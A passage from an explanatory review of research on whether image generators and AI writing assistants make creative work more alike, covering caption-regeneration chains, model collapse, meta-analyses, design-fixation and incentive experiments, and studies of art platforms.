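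Some of the lost variety can be recovered without retraining the model. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) presents a method for steering a trained model towards more varied pictures as it generates them. The method made Qwen-Image's pictures more diverse while barely changing how well they fit the prompt. Qwen-Image's pictures therefore look alike partly because of how people run the model, and its developers could offer users a setting for variety.

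### Passing pictures back and forth

In a study published in the journal *Patterns* in December 2025, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau examined what happens when nobody directs an image generator after the first prompt. Stable Diffusion XL generated a picture from a short, unusual prompt. LLaVA, a model that describes images, captioned it, and Stable Diffusion XL generated the next picture from the caption alone. The researchers ran 700 of these chains for 100 rounds each, at seven settings of randomness.

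The chains ended in about twelve motifs, including stormy lighthouses, grand interiors and cities at night. The researchers called the results "visual elevator music". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generators Resort Back to the Same 12 Photo Styles* (2025) quotes one starting prompt, which described an old book with exactly eight pages in a forgotten language. Another prompt, about a prime minister trying to sell a fragile peace deal, led to a formal room with nobody in it.

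According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the pictures also converged on generic motifs with four other image generators and four other captioning models, with longer prompts and with more randomness. In chains of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures stabilized after about 100 but sometimes switched to another generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze attributes much of this to the training data, whose common denominator is "what we take pictures of".

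It is unsurprising that the chains lost the content of their starting prompts, because each picture depended only on the previous caption. Once a caption omitted the prime minister, he could return only by chance. Even if 95% of the original details survived each round, only about 0.6% would be left after 100 rounds. Such a process tends to drift towards whatever it reproduces most reliably. The small number of subjects the chains ended on is more informative, since they could in principle have drifted to hundreds.

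Ahmed Elgammal, who led the work on the Creative Adversarial Network, sees the experiment as evidence about culture. In *‘Visual elevator music’* (2026), he argues that images start to look alike before any model trains on generated pictures, because repeated translation between words and images keeps only what is familiar and easy to describe. He thinks culture increasingly goes through a similar process as software summarises, regenerates and ranks what people make, and he concludes that "cultural stagnation is no longer speculation."

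That conclusion goes well beyond the experiment, which included no artists or audiences. A person who wanted a prime minister in the picture would notice when he disappeared and put him back. Elgammal concedes that most people don't ask AI systems to describe and redraw their own pictures endlessly, and he treats the setup as a diagnostic tool.

Human copying chains also lose detail and converge. In the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), people redrew a picture from memory, each seeing only the previous person's version. A stylised Egyptian owl gradually became an ordinary cat. Elgammal accepts that people also lose details when they turn a picture into words or words into a picture. To show that generators are worse, researchers would need to give people and models the same task and compare how many different endings they reach.

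Some evidence comes from loops closer to ordinary use. In *Exposing Blindspots*, models edited a picture five times in a row. Human ratings of quality and cultural accuracy fell sharply, even though each instruction named the country and subject again. An automatic measure of fit to the prompt hardly changed. *Self Cannibalizing AI* (2024), a piece of artistic research, found that Stable Diffusion's pictures also converged on a few patterns when the artists repeatedly fed them back into the program. Both results are warnings for artists who edit images repeatedly, but neither study involved a person who could look at each result and change the next instruction.

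### How much does human direction help?

In *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human–AI gap in visual creativity*, Rondini, Alvarez-Martin and colleagues (2025) compared people with an image generator given different amounts of human guidance. Twenty-seven visual artists and 26 non-artists looked at 12 abstract shapes for 45 seconds each. For each shape, they listed what it made them imagine, then had up to two minutes to develop one idea into a drawing.

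The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on these drawings and gave it the same shapes. In the self-guided condition, the prompt asked only for a monochromatic children's drawing. In the human-inspired condition, the prompt also included an idea chosen at random from the participants' answers, such as "whale" or "bridge". Without knowing where the drawings came from, 255 people rated drawings from all four groups on five qualities, including originality and how much they liked each one.

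| Group | Drawings | Creativity score relative to visual artists |
|---|---|---|
| Visual artists | 283 | 0 |
| Non-artists | 265 | −0.42 |
| Generator with a human idea | 230 | −0.51 |
| Generator without one | 222 | −0.97 |

A single idea closed nearly half of the generator's gap with the artists and most of its gap with the non-artists. The remaining 0.09 gap with the non-artists could be due to chance. GPT-4o's ratings of the same drawings showed no significant overall difference between human and generated work, so scoring with a model like it would have missed the difference that human raters saw.

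The experiment measured how creative the images were, not how alike they were. The self-guided generator was also a weak comparison, because its prompt included no subject and no instruction to be original. The researchers didn't test ideas written by a language model or drawn from a random list of nouns, so the improvement may have come from having a definite subject, whether or not a human chose it.

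Other measurements better show how much of the sameness comes from prompts that lack detail. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the bare names with detailed captions based on real photographs, the generated images covered much more of the variety found in real photographs. The newer models improved considerably, but texture hardly improved. Detailed prompts can apparently restore much of the variety in subject and composition, while texture depends more on the model.

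The source of the added detail matters too. The captions and the hidden rewrites that Urman and colleagues studied both made prompts longer. The captions described a different real scene each time, but the rewriting models kept adding the same snow and chalets. A user's own details will make images less alike only as far as they differ from what others ask for, so variety depends on people as well as models.

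### Training on generated pictures

Generators could produce more uniform images over time if developers train them on other generators' pictures. In *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues used the term "model collapse" for the resulting deterioration, in which rare cases disappear first.

Suppose a collection of 1,000 pictures includes one in a rare style. A model learns the proportions perfectly and makes 1,000 new pictures, which become the training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is in the rare style is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%. Once the style is missing, later models can't learn it. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84%, even with no errors or bias toward common styles in any model. Guidance and preference tuning would usually make it disappear faster.

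*Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (2025) analyses a text model and an image model that influence each other, and distinguishes two ways the image model can deteriorate. Its average picture for a given text can drift from the original average, or its pictures can cluster more tightly around the average. A generator might therefore lose variety while keeping its old style, or the reverse.

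Keeping the original data largely prevents collapse. In the example, if developers add each new batch to the old pictures instead of replacing them, the rare picture stays in the collection, though its share may shrink. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each generation's data replaces the last, but never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.6) times its first-generation size if the data accumulates. They saw the same contrast in experiments with language and image models.

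Developers still have large collections from before generated pictures were common, so they don't have to train only on recent output. But they disclose little about what they use. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI named its datasets for early versions of Stable Diffusion, but in 2024 described the data for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large only as "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data", without giving proportions. "Synthetic" can refer to captions as well as images. OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 mostly on model-written captions, but giving a real photograph such a caption doesn't remove its unusual details.

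To make fast versions of image generators, which need only a few rounds of noise removal, developers openly train one model on another's behaviour. In the test by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, classifiers trained on pictures from the fast versions recognised real photographs less accurately than those trained on pictures from the originals. Accuracy fell from 30.5% to 10.3% for Stable Diffusion XL, from 28.2% to 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 19.3% to 16.1% for FLUX. The fast versions differ from the originals in speed as well as training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from another model. But it suggests that people who choose a generator for its speed may get less varied images.

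## Does working with AI make people's work more alike?

When an image generator nearly always draws wooden tables, people can still ask for glass, reject the first result, or take an idea from it and draw the rest themselves. To find out how much of the model's uniformity remains in finished work, researchers have some people work with AI and others without it, then compare how similar the works within each group are. Most of these experiments use stories or lists of ideas, and only a few use pictures.

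### The average effect

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) is a meta-analysis that statistically averages 61 results from 19 separate studies. According to *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026), a PsyPost article about the analysis, the researchers searched for studies from 2022 to early 2026 that compared people using generative AI with people working alone. Many of those studies measured similarity with text embeddings, while others asked human experts how varied the answers were.

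On average, the AI users' work was more alike. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same 19 studies, reports an effect size of d = 0.334. This means that if every work were scored on how much it resembles the rest of its group, the AI users' average score would be about a third of a standard deviation higher than the other group's. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from its own group's average.

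WISE's *Effect Sizes Review*, a statistics tutorial, repeats the statistician Jacob Cohen's rough guide, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, an effect of 0.334 means that the curves overlap by about 87%. If one person were picked at random from each group, the AI user's work would be the more typical of its group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect, so nobody could tell from a single picture or story that AI had made it more conventional.

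A small effect can still matter. The same tutorial points out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks is important even though it is below 0.10. De Rooij and Biskjaer argue that AI's effect is often subtle in any single case but may become meaningful because so many people use these tools.

De Rooij and Biskjaer sorted the studies by task into divergent thinking (such as listing unusual uses for a paperclip), idea generation for a defined problem (such as improving public transport), writing, and visual art. The effect was strongest in idea generation. They found no strong evidence of differences among the other three, including between visual art and writing, but most of the data came from text tools, so they could easily have missed a real difference.

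A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, which probably makes people more willing to accept the one the AI suggests. If so, working with AI should increase similarity more among designers who follow a client's brief than among painters who can choose any subject.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas stayed more alike on later tasks done without AI. They call this evidence preliminary because only a few studies tested for the effect. If later studies confirm it, a painter who uses a generator for sketches might repeat some of its visual patterns in pictures she makes without it.

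An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss of diversity, with an effect of −0.86. That figure came from only a few studies, so the later, smaller estimate is more reliable. The 2025 meta-analysis had more data on the quality of individual work, and found that people with AI did better than people without it, with an effect of 0.27. Together, the two analyses suggest that AI typically improves one person's work by about as much as it reduces variety across people.

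### Better stories, but more alike

In the best-known demonstration of this pattern, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Using the AI was optional, but 88% of those offered it did. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing at first that some of the writers had used AI.

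| Change compared with writing alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

"Usefulness" here means how suitable the story was for its readers and how likely it was to become a published book. AI ideas made the average story more similar by only a small amount on a 100-point scale, but that was about a tenth of the range among stories people wrote alone, which differed by 8.1 points from the most typical to the least. The stories also became more similar to the AI's suggestions, which is good evidence that the writers anchored on what they had read.

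AI mostly helped the less creative writers. Before writing, participants took a quick creativity test in which they listed ten words as different from each other as possible. High scorers wrote well-rated stories with or without AI. Among low scorers, access to five AI ideas raised novelty by 10.7% and usefulness by 11.5%, bringing their stories level with those of the high scorers. The weak version of the bounded-creativity argument predicts this gain in personal reach.

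Individual improvement and collective convergence can readily occur together, though *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) calls the combination a "genuine paradox". If a teacher gives a whole class the same good tip, every essay may improve and all the essays will share the tip. The paper cites a study by Moon, Green and Kushlev, which found that human essays added two to eight times as much to collective diversity as GPT-4 essays did. But that study compared people with a model, so it is weak evidence of what people do with a model's help. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski tested this more directly and found that people who brainstormed with ChatGPT produced ideas that clustered together more than the ideas of people without it.

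### Is this a social dilemma?

Doshi and Hauser say their result resembles a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does best by acting in a way that leaves everyone worse off. In overfishing, the usual example, each crew earns more by catching more fish, whatever the other crews do, but the fish run out if they all do it.

An example with invented numbers makes the analogy exact. Suppose ten writers sell stories to the same readers. Each writer who uses AI makes her own story worth 8 points more, but lowers the value of all ten stories, including hers, by 1 point because readers see more of the same thing. She therefore ends up 7 points better off by using AI, whatever the others do. But if all ten use it, each gains 8 points and loses 10, so they would all be better off agreeing not to use it.

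If the penalty were half a point instead of 1, each writer would gain 8 points and lose 5, so all of them would be better off if everyone used AI. Variety would still fall, but the writers would no longer face a dilemma. Doshi and Hauser measured the individual gain and the rise in similarity, but not how much readers mind similarity. Each rater saw six stories drawn at random from all the groups, so none of them read dozens of AI-assisted stories in a row.

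The example also assumes that readers punish all writers equally. If readers got tired of typical stories and paid more for unusual ones, some writers would have a reason to give up AI or use it differently, which would partly offset the sameness. Art buyers often pay for distinctiveness, but a company that needs a picture for its newsletter may be happy with a typical one.

### Sketching with an image generator

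Psychologists studied how examples constrain designers long before AI image generators existed. In classic experiments, Jansson and Smith gave all participants the same design problem but showed only some of them a sample solution. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, but those who had seen the sample made designs more like it. Researchers call this design fixation.

In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) tested whether an image generator helps people escape design fixation. They gave 60 people with some experience of visual design 20 minutes to sketch as many avatars as they could for a kind, intelligent chatbot. Everyone saw the same example avatar, which had 14 distinctive features. Twenty people had no further help, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could use Midjourney V4, which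 made four pictures for each prompt. All three groups drew their own ideas on paper.

Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the 14 features reappeared in each sketch. Raters also sorted all 277 sketches into 83 kinds, so the researchers could count how many kinds each person drew and how many other people drew the same ones. The first row below shows the estimates from the researchers' statistical model, converted to percentages.

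| | No aid | Google Images | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example's features in a typical sketch | 24% | 33% | 35% |
| Probability that the aid reduced the number of sketches | – | 98% | 76% |
| Probability that the aid reduced the variety of a person's sketches | – | 92% | 86% |
| Other participants who drew nothing of the same kind | 86% | 85% | 83% |

People with Midjourney copied nearly five of the example's features, while those with no aid copied a little over three. The generator never saw the example, but Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suggest that people can fixate both when they write the prompt and when they respond to the pictures. Someone with the example fresh in her mind may ask for something like it, and the generator then produces four more pictures of the same sort. In other cases, people moved away from the example but fixated on the generator's pictures instead,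 which the researchers call "fixation displacement".

But the results for Google Images are almost the same. The difference in copying between the two tools is much smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate, and image search appears to have reduced number and variety at least as much as the AI generator did. The experiment is therefore good evidence that looking at pictures while sketching increases copying, but it provides little evidence that generated pictures are worse than found ones.

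Originality is a partial exception. A typical sketch in the no-aid group showed the same kind of avatar that about 8 of the 59 other participants had drawn, compared with about 10 for the Midjourney group. The Midjourney effect is small but fairly clear, while the image search effect could easily be zero. Of the four measures, originality comes closest to collective diversity, since it counts how often different people had the same idea.

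Using the tools also took up part of the 20 minutes. Once the researchers controlled for the time people spent sketching, Midjourney users no longer seemed to draw fewer avatars. A professional who spends a week on a character would spend a smaller share of that time on prompts, and would have a much better generator than the May 2023 version.

### Posters by beginners and experts

*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, published in *Information Systems Research*, reports two experiments with more encouraging results. In the laboratory, 192 students each designed a poster to promote a rural county in southeast China. The 84 who were studying design counted as experts. The researchers split the work into an ideation stage, for brainstorming and rough designs, and an implementation stage, for turning one idea into a finished poster. They randomly assigned students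 to have the image generator Stable Diffusion in the first stage, the second, both or neither.

Three design professionals then rated the work from both stages on seven-point scales. AI in the ideation stage raised novelty by 76%, relevance by 24% and complexity by 97%, and experts and beginners gained about equally. Beginners who had AI only in the implementation stage also benefited, but design students' posters were not significantly more creative with it, and the students took 57% longer to finish them.

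The second experiment used the same setup with 120 working designers, a newer generator (Midjourney V6.1) and a real competition to advertise a local farm product. AI again raised the ratings of their early ideas. Designers who had AI only for implementation spent about 15 more minutes on the task without a significant gain in quality. Screen recordings showed that they made an average of 16.3 revisions, compared with 13.0 for those without AI. The researchers argue that the generator's output doesn't fit experts' well-practised ways of finishing a design.

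Some of the gain in ideation may come from comparing generated images, which look finished, with rough sketches. A rater may find the finished-looking image more complex and even more novel. The later results fit this explanation. Among the professionals, those who used AI only for ideation were 2.7 points ahead on novelty after the first stage. Their designs then improved by about 1.1 points less than those of the designers without AI, which would still leave a large lead of about 1.6 points.

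The poster and avatar experiments measured different things, so the poster researchers' conclusion that AI reduces fixation does not necessarily contradict the avatar experiment. In the avatar experiment, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues counted features copied from an example. The poster researchers looked at novelty ratings and at the number of ideas people tried, which rose from 1.85 to 3.67 among the professionals. Someone can try twice as many ideas and still borrow from an example in each. The tasks also differed, since the avatar designers had to draw everything by hand and the poster designers could use the generated images directly.

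Neither poster experiment measured how much different people's posters resembled one another. The AI-assisted posters could have been more alike than the others even if each one looked novel to the judges, as happened with Doshi and Hauser's stories. Anyone with the original files could check this by computing an embedding for each poster and comparing how similar the posters are within each group.

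### Paying people to be different

Participants in an online experiment have little reason to avoid being typical, unlike a children's illustrator who needs her portfolio to stand out. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, tested how much this difference in incentives matters in two writing experiments. In one, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words, and in the other, 400 people each wrote a sales pitch for a digital camera.

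Half of the participants wrote alone, and half wrote with a general-purpose AI assistant that they had to use at least once. Within each half, some could earn a bonus for good technique, and others competed for bonuses that went only to the most original entries. Jo and Raghavan compared the resulting texts using seven embeddings, some designed to capture content and others style.

AI made the texts more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. Among people using AI, originality bonuses made the sales pitches more varied on six of the seven embeddings. The effect on stories was mostly in the same direction but wasn't statistically significant. Even with the bonuses, AI users' texts remained less varied than those of people writing without AI in both experiments.

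Jo and Raghavan saved every participant's text every five seconds, so they could see where the variety came from. Most people asked the AI for a complete draft, and these drafts were very similar. Many of the stories opened with a character waking up. By the embedding measures, the first drafts were on average 43% more alike than the final texts. People then rewrote the drafts, and in the story experiment the wording became about as varied as in stories people wrote alone, but the underlying narratives and style stayed more alike.

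People who rewrote more ended up with more varied work. In the story experiment, those who kept little of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those written without AI. Copying less may not have caused the difference, because writers who already had a strong idea may have been both less willing to copy and more original. Extra effort on the prompt seems to have helped less. Story writers competing on originality spent up to 50% longer on their prompts than the others, without a matching gain in variety.

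Experience with AI didn't keep people's work from becoming more alike either. Participants who had used AI more tended to keep more of its text. Texts written for originality bonuses scored somewhat lower on technique, and an artist who wants to stand out may also have to accept weaker technique.

### What happens as more people use AI?

Experiments usually compare a group in which everyone has AI with a group in which nobody does, but in real populations some people use AI and others don't. In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026) worked out how diversity should change as the share of AI users rises, and tested their prediction on short texts.

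Their starting point is average pairwise distance. If a fraction x of people use AI, a random pair of works consists of two AI-assisted works with probability x², two unassisted works with probability (1 − x)², and one of each with probability 2x(1 − x). So

diversity = (1 − x)² · H + 2x(1 − x) · M + x² · A

where H is the average distance between two unassisted works, A the distance between two assisted works, and M the distance in a mixed pair. What happens at low levels of adoption depends largely on M. Suppose H is 0.6 and A is only 0.3.

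| Share of people using AI | Diversity if M = 0.6 | Diversity if M = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 20% | 0.588 | 0.620 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.575 |
| 100% | 0.300 | 0.300 |

If AI-assisted works are unlike what people make alone, the first ones add variety even though they resemble one another. In the right-hand column, diversity stays above its original level until 40% of people have adopted AI, after which the similarity among AI-assisted works outweighs the variety they add. Two researchers could therefore study the same tool, one early in its adoption and one late, and reach opposite conclusions about its effect on collective diversity.

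Nguyen and colleagues collected 50 answers for each of eight tasks under each of 11 arrangements for dividing the work. In one task, people had to explain why the stars were disappearing one by one. Some people answered that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that the world was an illusion whose artist was rubbing the stars out. Three of the model's answers all involved dark matter moving across the galaxy.

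Diversity fell fastest when the researchers assumed that AI users copied the model's answer. It fell less when people edited the model's draft or the model edited theirs. The best arrangement for diversity was for the AI to suggest ideas and people to write the answer. When everyone worked this way, explanations were more varied than when people worked alone, and stories were only slightly less varied. Results were less diverse when people supplied the ideas and the AI wrote the text.

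Varying the AI also increased diversity in most cases. In some arrangements, the researchers replaced the single model with a random choice from five models by different developers and gave the models a range of personas. In these arrangements, diversity sometimes peaked when only part of the population used AI, as in the right-hand column above. The researchers changed the models and personas together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

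In these experiments, Nguyen and colleagues assigned people to different arrangements instead of letting them choose whether to adopt AI, then simulated adoption by mixing their answers. If the most conventional or the most adventurous writers adopt AI first in practice, the curve will look different.

### Mixed groups of people and machines

Artists also respond to one another's work, so AI's influence can spread to people who never use it. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, studied this using small artificial societies, each a grid of 25 positions. In every round, a person or GPT-4o at each position chose a story from a neighbouring position, elaborated on it and passed it on. Every grid began with the same story about a man called John who can't find his key because his cat is playing with it inside the house.

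After 25 rounds, the grids that were half human and half AI had the most varied stories. The AI-only grids started with more variety, but it declined as their stories drifted towards space. The human-only grids were the least varied on average, because people kept details such as John, the cat and the keys. The researchers suggest that mixed grids did well because people preserved parts of the story while the AI kept introducing new material.

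This reverses the usual finding that people working alone are more diverse than people working with AI. The shared starting story is the likely reason. Shiiku and colleagues measured diversity by how few words the stories had in common, so the human grids scored lower because they kept writing about John's key. In most other experiments, people had no starting story and used their own material. The result is probably more relevant to artists who remix a popular image than to painters who work on different subjects. Raters also found the mixed grids' stories slightly less creative than the human-only ones, scoring them 2.3 out of 5 compared with 2.5, while the AI-only stories scored 3.6.

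Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied where a person makes the most difference in writing a story. They split the work into a chain of stages (planning, writing, and two rounds of review and revision), with a different contributor at each. Stories from all-AI chains were rated more creative than those from all-human chains but were less varied. The researchers then put one person into an otherwise all-AI chain.

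A human planner increased diversity, and the increase lasted through all the later AI stages without lowering the creativity ratings. A human reviser at the end also increased diversity, but those stories got lower ratings. People who wrote the first draft from an AI's plan, or who only reviewed it, made much less difference.

Li and colleagues' result for planning is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that diversity was higher when people did the writing, because the comparisons are different. Adding a human plan to a fully automated process increases variety. If people are going to be involved anyway, having them produce the final version preserves more variety.

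### From stories to pictures

No published experiment has repeated these tests of incentives, adoption and mixed groups with images, so their relevance to art depends on whether the same mechanisms operate there. Anchoring almost certainly does, since the avatar designers took features from pictures much as Doshi and Hauser's writers took plots from GPT-4, and people took features from sample designs before generators existed.

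The benefit of editing is less likely to carry over to images. Jo and Raghavan's writers recovered most of the lost variety by rewriting, but someone who can't draw can change a generated face only by asking the generator for another one. Since more careful prompts did little to make the stories more varied, beginners' pictures may stay closer to the generator's defaults than beginners' stories do.

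Trained artists can repaint whatever they dislike. The poster researchers treated the professionals' extra revisions as a loss of efficiency, which they are for a designer with a deadline. But if what holds for stories also holds for pictures, those revisions may also keep one designer's poster from looking like another's. Companies that sell generators mostly advertise the time they save, which encourages people to skip revising.

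Artists could also get variety by mixing models, as Nguyen and colleagues did, but switching brands may not be enough. Dolan describes an experiment by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett in which 22 chatbots gave answers much more alike than those of 102 people. Image generators offer more ways to vary the results, because an artist can fine-tune one on her own drawings or start from her own sketch. Both methods add her material at the beginning, which is roughly what the human planners did in Li and colleagues' chains. If thousands of people instead pick the same popular style code, it will make their pictures more alike in a way that didn't affect the writers in these experiments.

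## What happened on art platforms where artists took up generators?

Art-sharing websites hold years of finished pictures by people who picked their own subjects, so they are a better guide than short experiments to what artists ordinarily do with image generators. But the artists chose for themselves whether to use AI, so those who took it up may already have differed from the rest, or may have been about to change their work anyway.

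### More pictures, but less novel on average

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million works by about 53,000 artists on one of the largest art-sharing platforms. They identified about 5,800 artists who had used generators from tags such as "Midjourney" and posts in communities reserved for AI art. Dolan (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and the emergence of “generative synesthesia”*, reports that these artists took up AI between January 2022 and June 2023.

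Zhou and Lee compared how the adopters' work changed with how the work of artists who had not adopted AI changed over the same months. This comparison cancels out anything that affected everyone on the platform, such as a new page layout.

In the month they adopted a generator, artists posted on average about 7 more works than expected, a rise of 50%. The next month they posted about 15 more than expected, roughly double their usual output. The gain later shrank to about 25%. The share of views that led to a favourite, the platform's version of a like, also rose, from about 2% before adoption to 3% by the sixth month. Zhou and Lee call this ratio "value", but it measures popularity on one website when generated pictures were still a curiosity.

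An artist in a burst of enthusiasm may both post more and try a new tool, which could make the tool appear to cause the extra posting. Zhou and Lee ran several tests for this. They also compared the adopters with weighted mixtures of other artists whose earlier histories were similar. The results held up, though no such test can rule out every hidden difference between the groups.

To measure novelty, the researchers used one network to generate a short description of each picture and another to turn the description into an embedding. A picture's content novelty is the distance between its embedding and those of earlier pictures. A third network computed an embedding directly from the image, which gave a separate score for visual novelty. Average content and visual novelty both fell among adopters. Peak content novelty, which reflects the most unusual subjects, rose slightly in the first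 few months, but the increase was only marginally significant. Peak visual novelty fell.

It is tempting to conclude that the adopters' pictures became more alike, and Zhou told Dolan that they were "becoming increasingly similar in content and styles over time". The measure shows something a little different. For the cosine distance that Zhou and Lee used, a picture's average distance from an archive is

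1 − x · m

where x is the picture's embedding, scaled to length 1, and m is the average of all the embeddings in the archive. A picture therefore counts as novel if it points away from the archive's average. A hundred near-identical pictures of something rare would all get high scores. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* argues that much of the disagreement about AI comes from mixing up novelty, which belongs to a single work, and diversity, which belongs to a group of works. Zhou and Lee's result shows that adopters moved towards the middle of what was already on the platform. That probably made their pictures more alike too, but they could have spread out around the middle.

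Zhou and Lee suspect that artists were using formulaic prompts and sharing the same fine-tuned models. Both were common on CivitAI, a site where people exchange modified versions of Stable Diffusion. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) examined more than six million prompts that users submitted there between October 2023 and April 2024. In the first months, about 70% of the prompts were near-duplicates of others, not counting exact repeats. By April, more than 83% were. The variety of the pictures generally rose until February 2024, then fell at about the same time as the variety of the wording.

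A new family of models called Pony Diffusion, released in January 2024, may explain much of that change. Users got the best results from it by including a fixed string of quality tags, which appeared in almost 40% of prompts in February and in none before. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic compared only about the first 20 words of each prompt, so if people put the tags first, two prompts could count as near-duplicates even if they asked for quite different things. The number of topics people asked for changed much less than the wording. Pony Diffusion was also built largely around anime, cartoon and furry art, which could have made the pictures more alike whatever people typed.

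The rise in peak content novelty is harder to interpret than the falling averages, because an artist who posts twice as many pictures has twice as many chances to post a very unusual one. Suppose each picture has a 1% chance of having a very unusual subject. An artist who posts 14 a month then has about a 13% chance of posting at least one. If she posts 29 a month but takes less care, so that the chance per picture drops to 0.7%, she still has an 18% chance. Her peak novelty would tend to rise while her average fell, even if the generator gave her no ideas. Extra output should have raised peak visual novelty in the same way, so its fall is fairly strong evidence that generators narrowed the look of these artists' work.

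### Measuring the idea frontier

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 creators on an art platform from August 2021 to December 2023 to find out how much of the growth at the edge came from volume. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, they matched artists who used AI at some point with artists who never did, based on traits such as prominence on the platform and how much they had posted before generators arrived. They repeated the matching 1,000 times with different samples.

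Zhou and colleagues built an idea frontier for each group, the convex hull around everything the group had made. As before, a network described each picture in words, and they converted the words to an embedding. Computing a convex hull around so many points in 384 dimensions is infeasible, so they compressed the embeddings to five dimensions. Every hull started with the same 21,384 fine-art paintings, so artists got no credit for subjects within the range of those paintings. The pictures at the corners of the hull are the frontier works, which they treat as H-creative, or new in history.

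The matched group shows how much the frontier would probably have grown without AI. The two groups' frontiers were about the same size before the first version of Midjourney came out in February 2022, and little changed immediately afterwards. The adopters' frontier began to exceed the matched group's after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. The gap then widened gradually, through many small extensions and few big leaps.

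Zhou and colleagues think the openness of Stable Diffusion may explain the timing. Users could fine-tune it on obscure subjects, share the results and control poses and layouts, none of which the early Midjourney allowed. This is plausible, but there is a simpler explanation. In Zhou and Lee's earlier data, nearly all adoption came after May 2022. If the same was true here, most of the "adopters" were not yet using AI in the months after Midjourney's release, so their frontier would probably not have moved much. Many more of them were using it by the time Stable Diffusion 1.5 arrived, and any popular generator might have expanded the frontier then.

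### Productivity and dilution

The adopters made far more pictures than the people they were matched with, and may have reached the frontier more often just by trying more often. Zhou and colleagues call this the productivity effect. They also considered two ways AI might change an artist's chance of reaching the frontier with each picture. A human-AI effect would raise that chance, for example if an unexpected output gave her an idea to develop. A dilution effect would lower it if she took less care over each picture because she could make so many.

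To remove the effect of volume, the researchers randomly dropped about 48% of the adopters' pictures so that both groups had the same number. They then rebuilt the hull and counted its corners again.

| Adopters' pictures included | Frontier works compared with non-adopters |
|---|---|
| As many as the non-adopters made | 2.1% fewer |
| All of them | 2.2% more |

The extra pictures therefore added about 4.3 percentage points on average, and the gain reached 6.6% by the end of 2023. When output was equal, AI users did slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues found no evidence of a human-AI effect beyond what the number of pictures could explain.

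Geometry partly explains why almost twice as many pictures gave so few extra frontier works. A picture is a corner of the hull only if it lies outside the hull formed by all the others, and this gets harder as pictures are added. If subjects were scattered in a five-dimensional bell curve, the number of corners would grow roughly with the square of the logarithm of the number of pictures. Going from 100,000 pictures to 200,000 would then add about 12% more corners, even if the artists' ideas stayed just as good. Some corners also belong to the old paintings in the starting set, which makes any percentage change look smaller.

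The equal-output comparison measures the sum of the human-AI effect and the dilution effect. Some artists may well have got ideas from the generator while others became careless, with the harm from carelessness slightly greater than the benefit from the ideas. The study can't show how many artists were in each group.

Leaving out pictures at random also has a drawback, because an artist who could post only half as many would presumably drop her weakest ones. The 2.1% shortfall describes a typical batch of the adopters' posts, so it doesn't show that an artist who uses AI sparingly will have fewer original ideas. Another result supports this caution, since the artists whose subjects had been most varied before AI hardly increased their output after adopting it and seem to have kept their old rate of frontier works. Most of the gain from volume went to artists who had explored little before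 and began producing far more.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that the generator may simply have let artists carry out more of the combinations they could already think of. If so, the weak version of the bounded-creativity argument, that generators let more people realise their ideas, explains most of what happened at the frontier. The strong version also has some support, because a few of those ideas were unlike anything else in the data. But there is no sign that working with generators made people better at coming up with them.

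### Masterminds and the hive mind

Zhou and colleagues ranked the artists in each group by how many frontier works they contributed over the whole period, to see whether these works came from a few exceptional artists or from a large crowd. They call the top fifth of contributors "masterminds" and the rest the "hive mind".

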